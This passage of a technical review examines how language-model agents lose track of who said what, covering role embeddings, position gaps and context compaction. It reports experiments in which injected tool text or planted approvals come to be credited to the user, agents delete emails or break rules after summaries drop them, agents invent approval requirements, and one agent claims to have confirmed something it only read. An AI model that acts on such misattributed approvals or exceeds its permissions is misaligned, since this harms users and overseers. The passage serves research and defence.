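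A reminder sent as a system message in the middle of the conversation would have a true tag, for models that accept such messages, but the model might not recognise it as system text. gpt-oss-20b hardly represented its own system prompt as system text when other text came first, and Anthropic warns that two of its recent models may ignore a system message that follows a tool result. None of the reminder trials compared the same reminder under different tags, so any harm from a false tag remains unmeasured. A reminder could well improve compliance while worsening attribution.

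### Marking every token with its role

Role tags sit at the edges of a message, and the model has to carry the role from there to every word inside. Role embeddings remove the need for this step. A language model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second, learned list that depends only on the role:

$$E(x_t) = E_{\text{token}}(x_t) + E_{\text{role}}(r_t)$$

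Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $r_t$ is its role, which the program supplies. The four roles are system, user, data and the model's own output. The word "delete" therefore enters the network as a different vector in a user's request than in a file.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) gives each role another learned vector for use deeper in the model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role embeddings with new start and end tags for five ranks of text in Llama-3.1-8B. The role embeddings start at tiny random values so that, when training begins, the model behaves almost as it did without them.

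*ASIDE* (2025) distinguishes only instructions from data. It rotates the ordinary embedding of each data token by 90 degrees, because learning separate instruction and data embeddings for every token would double the size of the embedding table.

In theory, role embeddings are the most promising remedy for weak role marking in long contexts. The role is part of each token, so the model doesn't have to attend to a separate role tag that competes with everything else in the context, and the embedding is as strong at token 100,000 as at token 10. This argument is based on the design, and no test at long lengths supports it.

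Even with perfect role marking, the model would still have to find the right message among dozens from the same speaker. Wording might also outweigh the role embedding in deeper layers, as it can outweigh tags. If the harness mislabels a scheduled notice as user text, every word of the notice will be marked as the user's. ASIDE's two categories also can't separate a user's approval from a developer's rule if both count as instructions. A design with a category for the model's own output is better suited to a failure that users report in coding agents, where the model mistakes its own words for the user's.

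### Changing the position numbers

*The Illusion of Role Separation* strengthens the boundary between roles in a different way, after showing how easily training can fail to teach it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be read either as a question to answer or as input to the task in the system message. For example, if the task was to classify a question as factual, a matter of opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right answer was "Hypothetical".

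They then swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model's answers mostly stayed the same, though they should have changed if it relied on roles. It had learned which kinds of task to treat as instructions, whoever gave them. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced the problem. Of the trials here, this swap comes closest to testing attribution, because only the roles change and the words stay the same.

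But the model still relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the text. When the researchers put harmless general sentences before the main instruction in the system message, its success rate on one test dropped from 100% to below 50%. To separate the effect of distance from that of content, they kept the words the same and changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the text. As these numbers placed the instruction further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. This is unusually clear evidence that distance alone can weaken the special treatment of system text, though only in a model fine-tuned on short prompts.

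The remedy leaves a gap of $d$ in the position numbering between the system message and the user's. If the system message occupies positions 0 to 8, the user's message starts at $d + 9$ instead of 9, and the order within each message stays the same. After training with such gaps, the model separated the roles substantially better and depended less on shortcuts.

The method suits a short, two-message exchange better than a long conversation. In Llama models, attention depends on the difference between two position numbers, so a gap of 500 puts tokens as far apart as 500 tokens of ordinary text would. In a short prompt, only the gap creates that much distance, but in a long chat many messages by the same speaker are that far apart. Giving every change of speaker its own gap would also use up position numbers quickly. A hundred gaps of 500 would add 50,000, and Du and colleagues found that this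 kind of distance harms performance even when the extra positions hold nothing the model can attend to.

The same researchers also found that training meant to teach the instruction hierarchy can make a model less sensitive to roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the original instruction-hierarchy proposal, then gave it system messages that said when to refuse a request. A sentence lifting those restrictions appeared either in the user's message, where it had no authority, or in the system message, where it did. Before the training, the model refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. Afterwards it refused 99.8% and 99.2%, so the source of the sentence made almost no difference. A test with the sentence only in the user's message would have missed this change, because the model refused nearly every such request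 both before and after the training.

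## Trials of summarising the history

Compaction replaces most of the history with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model, so that a long run can continue. The agent then works from this shorter version, which may omit a message, or keep it but lose or change its speaker. Researchers have studied missing rules far more than missing speakers, but the few results on speakers are more relevant to this report.

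### What happens during compaction

*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, sets out the steps exactly. Before each call to the model, the harness counts the tokens in the history $H$. It compacts when

$$\tau(H) \ge \rho W$$

where $\tau$ counts tokens, $W$ is the size of the window and $\rho$ is a fixed fraction. The harness then sends the history to a model with an instruction $P$ to summarise it. It reserves a fifth of the window for the summary, so the space left for the history is about

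$$C = W - \tau(P) - 0.2\,W$$

Suppose the window holds 100,000 tokens, the instruction takes 500 and compaction starts at 90%. The history then has 90,000 tokens, but only 79,500 fit. The harness cuts the oldest steps of the agent's work until the rest fits, so roughly the first 10,500 tokens of that work never reach the summariser.

Once the summary is ready, the harness builds a new history from the system messages and one user message containing the summary, and discards all the turns in between. The role tags give the wrong author for two pieces of text. The harness supplied the instruction to summarise and a model wrote the summary, but both are sent in user messages.

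*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how other harnesses summarise a conversation. OpenAI's Codex sends the whole conversation to the summariser when the token count passes a threshold, while Claude Code first tries cheaper steps such as shortening large tool outputs. In all the agents the paper describes, later compactions start from the previous summary, not the original messages. Summarising the full record again for every question would be too expensive. The paper estimates that with Claude Fable 5, reducing a history of 800,000 tokens to a summary of 100,000 would cost $13 and take 26 minutes per question.

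### Four messages in two formats

Suppose an assistant that looks after office laptops has a history of four messages. The user says the disk is full. The assistant asks whether the old holiday videos are still needed, and meanwhile opens a notes file in the same folder. The tool returns several lines of notes that end with "The old videos can go." The assistant then reports that the videos take up 41 GB. The user hasn't answered the assistant's question.

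One kind of harness gives the summariser a list of four records, each with a role field and a content field. One record has "tool" in its role field and "The old videos can go" in its content field. The chat template turns the role field into a role tag, so the summariser has enough information to write, "A notes file says the old videos can go, but the user hasn't replied." It might still write only "The old videos can go", in which case the source is lost at this step.

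Another kind of harness flattens the history into one long piece of plain text, with an ordinary word such as "User" or "Tool" at the start of each message. The last line of the notes is now on its own line, some way below the word "Tool", and reads like an answer to the assistant's question. Only the layout shows that it belongs to the notes. A summariser that gets wrong where the notes end will write, "The user agreed that the old videos can go."

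The harness then deletes the four messages and returns the summary under the user tag. If the summary wrongly records that the user agreed, the agent can't detect the error from its context, even if it reads the tags perfectly.

A harness can instruct the summariser to preserve attribution. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces such a prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The prompt also forbids transferring a statement from one sender to another. However, OpenClaw passes the previous summary to the model under the label "User". The prompt does instruct the summariser to treat user text without a sender's ID as unattributed, which should at least stop it from crediting the old summary to a particular person.

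### Rules that vanish

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when a summary leaves out a rule. At the start of each episode, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It did some harmless work and then received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call. Seven models each ran nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, which gave 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition.

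With the full history in context, no agent broke its rule. After one compaction, 30% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 47% when the agent had never received the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Nearly all the violations were of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit. Models mostly refused to do things like deleting a production database, whether or not the summary mentioned a rule against it.

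For five of the models, Chen had a judge model check whether the rule was still in the compacted context. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it was still there and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. Some of these episodes contained text meant to make the summariser drop the rule, so summarisers probably keep rules more often in ordinary use. Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back, which is good evidence that the omission causes the violations.

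Chen's trial is weaker evidence that length does no harm by itself. Chen bases that claim on a comparison run only on GLM-5.1, which also obeyed the rule in an uncompressed history of just 5,900 tokens. A model might well follow a rule less reliably in an uncompressed history of 100,000 tokens.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, did use histories of that length. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to." At 100,000 tokens the harness compacted the history, and a scripted user message then told the agent to continue. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction, but did so in 30 afterwards. The summary omitted the condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). The trial had no sessions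 in which the agent received the same message with its full history intact, so the message itself may account for some of the deletions.

When the user restated the condition right after compaction, the agent still deleted something in 13 sessions. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. An agent with such a summary has the restated condition in its context, along with a false account of what the user asked for.

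Summaries of longer histories lost more of the users' conditions. Wang and colleagues inserted such conditions into other conversations and compacted the conversations at different lengths. In one set of agent runs, up to about 90% of the conditions survived when the history had 10,000 tokens. The share fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same size. Averaged over all the compaction methods they evaluated, only 17% of inserted conditions survived. Length did reduce what the agent remembered, but these losses are not confusion about who said what, because a condition missing from the summary cannot be attributed to the wrong speaker.

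### What the harness protects

Whether a rule survives compaction depends on where it came from. Chen gave three models the same company policies through different channels and compared violations before and after compaction. Violations didn't increase when the policy was in the system message, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was a user's standing instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and by 33 when it came from a tool. The harness never compacted the system message, so the agent still had the exact words. The difference therefore reflects which text the harness kept, not greater respect for some sources, and is little evidence of how well the models recognised system text.

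Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the shares of runs that broke the rule, with 15 runs behind each figure:

| Summary by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. The table mostly supports this, since every agent did well with GLM's summaries and GLM did badly with any other model's. But the agent also made a difference. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

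Chen proposes pinning, in which the harness keeps the rule out of the text it compacts and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of the actions that the rule allowed, so they hadn't just become more reluctant to act. Pinning works only for rules that someone can identify and quote, so it can't cover expectations that nobody has spelled out.

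Pinning also depends on the model correctly identifying who may change a rule. When later text was falsely presented as an update from the operator, agents broke pinned rules in 17% of runs. Adding a note that the rule came from the operator and that nothing in the conversation could override it reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that a model can't reliably verify authority when the only sign of it is more text in the same stream. These violations were failures of attribution, and they happened in short contexts.

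Wang and colleagues protect users' conditions in a similar way. A small model reads only the user's messages and keeps a list of standing conditions, which the harness appends to the summary. The list contained over 90% of the conditions, and compliance on multiple-choice tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Because the small model never reads tool output, it can't list a sentence from a notes file as the user's wish. This filter works only if the harness still has a reliable record of which messages came from the user.

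### Tool text that becomes the user's

Flattening puts that record at risk. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested nine coding harnesses with their own summarising prompts and their own ways of preparing the history. Dabirsiaghi works at the firm Pixee, and the paper is about attacks, but the measurements also show what happens to sources. In each trial a tool result contained an approval that the user had never given, and a judge model decided whether the summary recorded it as the user's own instruction. Each harness had 15 trials, spread over three models:

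| Harness | What the summariser receives | Tool text recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 100% each |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 93% |
| Cline | Flattened text | 87% |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Messages with role fields | 0% each |

The harnesses also have different prompts, but a second test suggests that format is the likely cause. In pi, summaries credited the user with the tool's words in 87% of trials when those words resembled a user message, but in only 6% when they didn't. The summariser was judging who had spoken by how the text looked, which is the only evidence available in flattened text. When Dabirsiaghi gave summarisers flattened text and warned them about instructions hidden in it, the rate fell by 7 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, but stayed at 46% or higher.

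The size of the history made no difference. Dabirsiaghi ran pi's summariser on seven histories of between 2,800 and 908,000 tokens, with three trials each, and it credited the user every time. The error neither grew nor faded when pi compacted its own summaries several times in a row. In a harness of this kind, a long conversation is risky because it triggers compaction, and the first compaction introduces the error. A user who compacts a short conversation by hand runs the same risk.

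Once it is in the summary, a false attribution influences an agent almost as much as a true one. In another test, fresh agents received a summary saying that the user wanted a certain file left alone, but their task required editing it. They planned to avoid the file in 98% of runs when the user had said so, in 92% when the words had come from a tool and in 6% when nobody had said anything.

A harness can catch many of these errors without relying on the model, because it usually still has the real user messages when the summary comes back. Dabirsiaghi's program checks each claim that the summary attributes to the user and relabels it as unattributed if it resembles the tool text more closely than anything the user wrote. This caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate claims. A stricter version that required the user's exact words relabelled at least 72%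 of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. Keeping the role fields worked better than either version.

### Permissions and prohibitions from nowhere

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for cases where an agent lost track of sources even though nobody was trying to deceive it. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, carried out office and coding tasks and summarised their own work. Chu checked each summary against a ledger for that task, which listed the allowed actions and who could approve the others.

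Errors were rare. Qwen's summaries stated a nonexistent restriction in 1.2% of cases and a nonexistent permission in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed the errors read only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

The false permissions often involved a mistake about a speaker's authority. Of 42 that Chu traced, 21 followed a remark by someone who could not approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". Another 18 followed a real approval that the approver had since withdrawn. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and reran the agent from the same point, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. With the full history, the agent took none. Chu pooled these runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

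The false restrictions tended to start in the model's own reasoning. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked the action with approval, often as a guess ("Before publishing, I might need approval"). The summary stated the guess as a requirement, so the next instance of the agent could not tell that it had been a guess. Chu cites an OpenAI report of a similar case in training, in which an agent obeyed restrictions its predecessor had invented.

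It's less clear how much these restrictions change behaviour. In the test that Chu had planned in advance, removing them hardly affected how often agents asked for confirmation (126 of 148 runs before and 119 after). Chu also tried to prevent false restrictions by changing the system prompt, which had said "Some actions need approval." When a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval replaced this one, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The change evidently helped the model stop treating its own guesses as requirements.

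### Taking the summary's word for one's own

Even an agent that knows it is reading a summary can lose track of where a claim came from. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one coding session in detail. A Qwen3.8-27B agent had worked out how to change the way a program copies text. The harness, Pi, then compacted the history before the agent had written any code. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from that moment many times with different kinds of compaction, and counted how often the agent carried on with its plan:

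| Method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Agent's and user's words kept verbatim, tool output and reasoning removed | 24 of 35 |
| Shortened digest of the record | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's standard summary | 13 of 35 |

The second method, Woolford's own design, also tells the agent what is missing and gives it a tool for searching the old record. With a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of this method that couldn't search old reasoning kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while the standard summary kept it in none.

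Pi doesn't show the summariser the agent's reasoning, where the agent had settled on its plan. Of the 35 standard summaries in the Qwen runs, 26 stated flatly that the change was impossible. Some agents then treated this conclusion as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim it had only read in the summary. Woolford and Suzuki call this a confusion of source. Pi labels the summary as a summary, and most of the agents knew it was one, but they didn't keep track of which claims came from it.

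This shows how an agent can come to vouch for something it never found out, though it isn't quite misattribution between roles, since the same model wrote and read the summary. The evidence is from a single case, and in the Qwen runs a summary's verdict had no clear link with whether the agent kept its plan.

Woolford and Suzuki also list mistaking who said what among the problems users report after compaction. This somewhat supports the idea that rewritten histories, rather than the amount of text, cause the misattributions Dwyer's readers noticed near the context limit.

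### How much a summary has to lose

A summary of limited size must lose some information, because there are far more possible histories than possible summaries. Some different histories must therefore produce the same summary, and they may differ only in who approved a deletion. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a model that has only the summary can't tell which of those histories it came from.

Tirmazi and colleagues turn this into an exact result by comparing compaction to a known problem in computer science. Alice has some data and sends Bob one message. Bob is then asked a question about the data and must answer it from the message alone. The summariser is in Alice's position and the model that reads the summary is in Bob's, so any method that works for one pair works for the other. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a set of questions with a given error rate is exactly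 as long as the shortest message Alice could send.

Known results about Alice and Bob therefore apply to agents. Suppose an agent has recorded which $N$ software packages a project uses, out of $U$ that exist, and must later answer without error whether any given package is among them. Its summary needs at least

$$N \log_2 \frac{U}{N}$$

bits. For 200 packages out of about a million, that is roughly 2,500 bits, and a more capable model can't get by with less. The theorem covers a single compaction, and assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary.

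By the same arithmetic, recording speakers takes little space. If a summary keeps $n$ statements and each came from one of $k$ roles, noting all the sources takes at most $n \log_2 k$ bits. For 40 statements and five roles, that is 93 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of plain text. Even writing "(user)" or "(tool)" after each statement would take only a few hundred characters. A summary that has to drop statements for lack of space can therefore almost always still name the speakers of those it keeps.

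Actual summaries can also lose much more information than they have to. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it, with a warning that the model would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list. The answers were wrong 51% to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time if it were the same size as the summary. With the full list in context, the error rate was 2%. Few agents need to memorise a list like this, so the test is better evidence of how far a written summary can fall short of the optimum than of how summaries perform in ordinary use.

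None of these limits applies if the agent can go back to the original history. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. If the agent keeps only a summary of fixed size, it must eventually forget some of the tosses, but not if the harness stores every message and lets the agent search them. A stored history with its role fields intact would also show who said what.

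A search tool helps only if the agent uses it. In Woolford and Suzuki's trial of the method with a search tool, agents made 37 searches over 35 runs, 29 for exact tool output and only 8 about earlier decisions or the design. An agent has even less reason to search when its summary lists a deletion as approved by the user, because nothing seems to be missing.

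## Trials of padding, cutting and clearing the history

A harness can also shorten the context by dropping old turns, the model's own replies or the entire history. If length itself harms performance, these cuts should help even when the agent has the same amount of work to do. Trials of these cuts have had mixed results. They measured task completion or answer quality, not whether the models correctly identified who had said what, so they provide only indirect evidence about role attribution.

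### Steps or tokens

A long run contains more text and more steps than a short one, and either could make an agent fail. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate these effects by testing nine models. In three of the four tasks, a model had to carry out between 2 and 32 operations, such as updating account balances or editing a short string, and report the result.

The model received the same operations in three ways. With the natural history, each instruction came in its own turn and everything stayed in the context. With the compressed history, the instructions came over the same number of turns, but the model had only recent turns and a record of the current state. In the "padded" version, all the instructions came in one message. (Despite the name, this version contained no filler.)

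Mittal measured the decline in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. To make the slopes easier to compare, the last column below assumes that a model starts with 80% success and then faces 16 times as many operations, which is four doublings:

| History | Change in log-odds per doubling | Success after four doublings, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 41% |
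| Compressed | −0.69 | 20% |
| All in one message | −0.40 | 45% |

The natural history gave the best results at every length because the single-message version started from a lower success rate. Their slopes were statistically indistinguishable, so splitting the work into turns didn't make the decline steeper.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the failures. The trial supports only the narrower conclusion that this way of shortening a context does harm, because compression removed information as well as length. A model that has recorded a wrong balance can recalculate it if the original instructions are still in the context, but may be unable to if they are gone. No version isolated the effect of length by adding text while keeping the operations fixed. The 32 short instructions also fill so little of a context window that the results can't show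 what happens at 100,000 tokens.

The shape of the decline is uncertain too. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$, and Mittal reports that this curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On this curve, a model that succeeds on 80% of 2-step tasks would succeed on $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, of 32-step tasks, far below the 41% that the pooled slope implies. Pooling easy tasks with hard ones could explain the gap. But Mittal also projects 24% success at 100 steps from an average $r$ of 0.61, even though $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero.

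Within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The models may have got worse as they went along, but errors carried over from earlier steps would produce the same pattern, since the models rarely recovered after a mistake.

In the fourth task, the agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain from one node to the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16 steps. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a chain current agents can follow.

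Some failures of coding agents are no more common in long runs than in short ones. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined 914 runs in which an agent edited the right part of a program but still submitted a wrong fix. In 97 of them, the agent had written something close to the correct fix and later spoiled it. The share of these cases stayed at 10% to 11% from the shortest quarter of the runs to the longest (the correlation with length was 0.001). In one run, the agent wrote the exact reference fix at turn 34. Fourteen turns later, it tried to make the same fix again and deleted a line that the program needed.

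Another pattern, repeated edits that were absent from the final version, appeared in 10.5% of the shortest runs and 52.9% of the longest. This is weak evidence that length causes failure, because an agent that keeps redoing its work makes the run longer. The definition also required at least three edits, which a short run has less room for. A shorter context might reduce these repeated edits, but there is no sign that it would have saved the 97 fixes.

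### Window size in long sessions

Changing the size of the context window is a better test of length, because the tasks can stay the same while the amount of retained text changes. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work through up to 40 coding tasks in one session. They compared the results with fresh sessions, in which the agent started each task with an empty context and none of its own files from earlier tasks.

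With a window of 200,000 tokens, the harness summarised older history whenever the window was nearly full. With a window of a million tokens, it kept almost everything, and sessions grew to about 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of coding tasks solved in fresh sessions and the change, in percentage points, in long ones:

| Model | Fresh session per task | Long session, 200,000-token window | Long session, million-token window |
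|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | −6.1 | −15.1 |

Every model did worst with the largest window, even though that window avoided nearly all the losses from summarising. This is strong evidence that very long histories hurt agents' performance on unchanged tasks. However, the result doesn't isolate reading ability, because the number of steps wasn't fixed. Agents with more history took fewer turns and wrote less, so some of the drop in performance may come from reduced effort.

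The averages don't show all of the damage from long sessions. With the smaller window, GPT-5.4's average hardly changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%.

Froger and colleagues also found that a very small window could lower accuracy on assistant tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as searching a user's contacts. Cutting the window from 200,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered accuracy in fresh sessions by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. In long sessions the effect was mixed. GPT-5.4's score on search tasks fell from 92.1% to 84.4%, while Opus 4.6's rose slightly, from 86.2% to 88.4%. Because the study tried the large and small windows on different tasks, the results don't show which size is best.

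The content of the history mattered too. On the smartphone tasks, agents wrote less from the second task onward, long before the 200,000-token window could fill up. They also reused their own scripts. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and in later tasks it kept assuming there were no more. Runs with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had every record. This comparison is observational, and the two kinds of script may have been used for different tasks.

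Old text can also lead to unauthorised actions without any misattribution. Suppose the user of the office laptop says "delete whatever you like" about a folder of temporary files, then starts a new task. In a long session, that message is still in the context with a correct user tag. The assistant could attribute the permission to the user correctly and still apply it to the wrong files. Clearing the history between tasks would prevent this.

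Training can reduce the need for clearing. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on smartphone tasks that followed a long earlier history. On coding tasks, which this training didn't include, the model's loss in long sessions shrank from 20.2 points to 6.0. Training on the same smartphone tasks without the earlier history left the loss at 21.9. Much of the difficulty with long sessions may therefore come from a lack of training on them.

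How much to cut also seems to depend on the agent. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to edit an agent's context before each step. On web-search questions, the editor raised the average accuracy of four agents from 24.2% to 33.6%. Without training, the same editor lowered the average to 22.0%, so removing text isn't enough. Editors trained for stronger agents learned to keep more of the original history than those trained for weaker agents.

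This kind of editing could cause role attribution errors. The editor can merge several messages and label the result as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. It has no label for tools, so a rewritten search result must be given one of those three roles. Yi and colleagues scored the agents' final output, which wouldn't necessarily show whether an agent had mistaken text from a web page for a message from its user.

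### Leaving out the model's own replies

A harness can cut the history by speaker instead of by age. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds, GPT-5.2 and three smaller open-weight models. For every user message after the first, each model answered with the full history and with shorter versions of it. GPT-5 judged which answer was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

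The table counts the models for which a shorter version did about as well as the full history or better. The criterion was generous, because it ignored small gaps even when they were statistically significant:

| What the model received | About as good on topic | About as good in quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each past reply cut to one sentence | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The latest exchange and the current message | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
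| All user messages, with past replies removed | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The current message only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The one-sentence version and the latest-exchange version used about an eighth of the context. Removing the replies worked less well. In this main test, however, other models had written the past replies in the original chats. When the history contained each model's own replies, the DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b did better without them, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with them.

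The cuts worked well partly because people often change the subject. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as answerable without any history. Another 30.5% referred back but gave concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1% referred back without giving such feedback, and some of these made no sense without the earlier reply. In one chat, the user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without its list of references, the model can't identify which one the user means. For both kinds of follow-up message, the answers GPT-5.2 wrote without seeing past replies won only about 30% of the comparisons.

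Past replies can also mislead a model. In one example, a user had received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug when the old reply was in the context, but wrote correct code without it. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found this kind of carry-over in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 answers (14.3%).

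To test whether length was responsible, Huang and colleagues took 96 of the flagged answers, replaced every past reply with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carry-over in any of the 96 new answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the replies causes the problem more than the amount of text. That is probably right, but the test makes the result almost inevitable, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. They also don't report rerunning the flagged cases with the original history, which would show how often the carry-over disappears by chance.

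In one answer from this test, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although the replies were random text that the researchers had inserted. The model followed the tag over the wording, taking text under the assistant tag to be its own even though it didn't fit the conversation at all. This is a single example from a spot check, but it is the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found with their probes.

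Removing past replies also helped when requests arrived in pieces, a setting in which Laban and Hayashi had suspected that models build on their own early guesses. On 103 such mathematics problems, accuracy partly recovered when the models could no longer see their earlier answers. In some of the problems that the models now got right, a detail they had invented early on had previously persisted for several turns and made the final answer wrong. Because the user's messages were the same in both versions, this is better evidence that premature answers contribute to errors than a correlation between early guesses and low scores.

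This remedy matters for role attribution because it removes the text that a model is most likely to mistake for settled fact. If the office assistant once wrote "I assume you no longer need the holiday video", and the harness removes that reply, the model can't later treat the assumption as the user's decision. But the improvement on the mathematics problems doesn't show that misattribution caused the errors, since a model can also rely on a guess that it correctly attributes to itself.

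Removing the assistant's replies can also obscure what the user agreed to. Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I delete the old report?", and the user answers, "Yes, go ahead." If the harness removes the question, the approval is still attributed to the user, but the history no longer shows what they approved. If the user has since mentioned the holiday video, the assistant could take the "yes" to be about the video instead. One-sentence summaries of the replies would avoid this problem if they kept the question.

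It also wouldn't prevent the failures that Claude Code users reported, because the model acted on its invented message immediately, before a harness would normally have removed it. In an agent's run, the model's own plans and tool calls make up most of the record of its work. Huang and colleagues tested ordinary chats, so their results don't show that an agent could do without that record.

### Resets and hand-off notes

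A context reset clears the context and starts a new agent, usually with a hand-off note from the old one. Anthropic contrasts this with compaction, which keeps the same agent going. The difference is small, because a harness that compacts everything except the system messages has in effect started a new agent with a note.

Anthropic compared compaction with resets while building agents that write whole applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing the context limit. Resets fixed this and compaction didn't, but resets also made the harness slower and more complicated and used extra tokens. With Opus 4.5 the tendency largely disappeared, so the developer dropped the resets and ran one continuous session with automatic compaction. This suggests that whether resets are needed can depend on the model, but it is one engineer's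 experience without published success rates, and it concerns stopping too early rather than confusing speakers.

The fresh sessions in Froger and colleagues' trial come closest to a controlled comparison. They were full resets without a note, while the long sessions with a 200,000-token window used compaction on the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about equally well either way, but DeepSeek v4 Pro did better with resets. However, each task came with complete instructions, so the agent lost nothing it needed when the harness cleared the history. A reset without a note would do much more harm in the middle of a single long task.

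A full reset removes every message along with its role tag, so the new agent can't misattribute an old remark or mistake its predecessor's question for the user's consent. It also can't tell whether the user ever agreed to anything. An assistant with a rule against deleting files without permission should then ask again, which is inconvenient but safe. Losing a prohibition is more dangerous, because if the user said "keep the video" and no standing rule protects it, the new agent has no reason not to delete it.

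A hand-off note restores some of this information, but like any summary, it leaves out the original role tags. Harnesses differ in how they introduce the note. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes the wording OpenAI's Codex uses, which tells the new model that "another language model" began the work and wrote the summary.

The Codex prompt and the one in *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compaction, both instruct the old agent to list important constraints, but neither instructs it to record who set them. Telling the new agent that a predecessor wrote the note identifies the note's author, but not the source of each claim in it.

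In Chu's trials, the new agent received the system prompt and its predecessor's summary but not the user's request, so it knew the task only from the summary. In one case, a person named Ben Mehta had approved a renaming and withdrawn the approval two steps later, but the summary still recorded a conditional approval. The new agent carried out the renaming in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler. In other summaries, the previous agent had recorded an approval to delete one record as if it covered others too.

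When Chu planted a false approval in a note and appended the correct permissions, the correction only partly overrode the false statement. Replacing the false statement with filler worked far better, reducing the number of runs with the unauthorised action from 53 to 1 out of 142. A harness that checks a note against the stored messages should therefore remove a false approval, not just append a correction.

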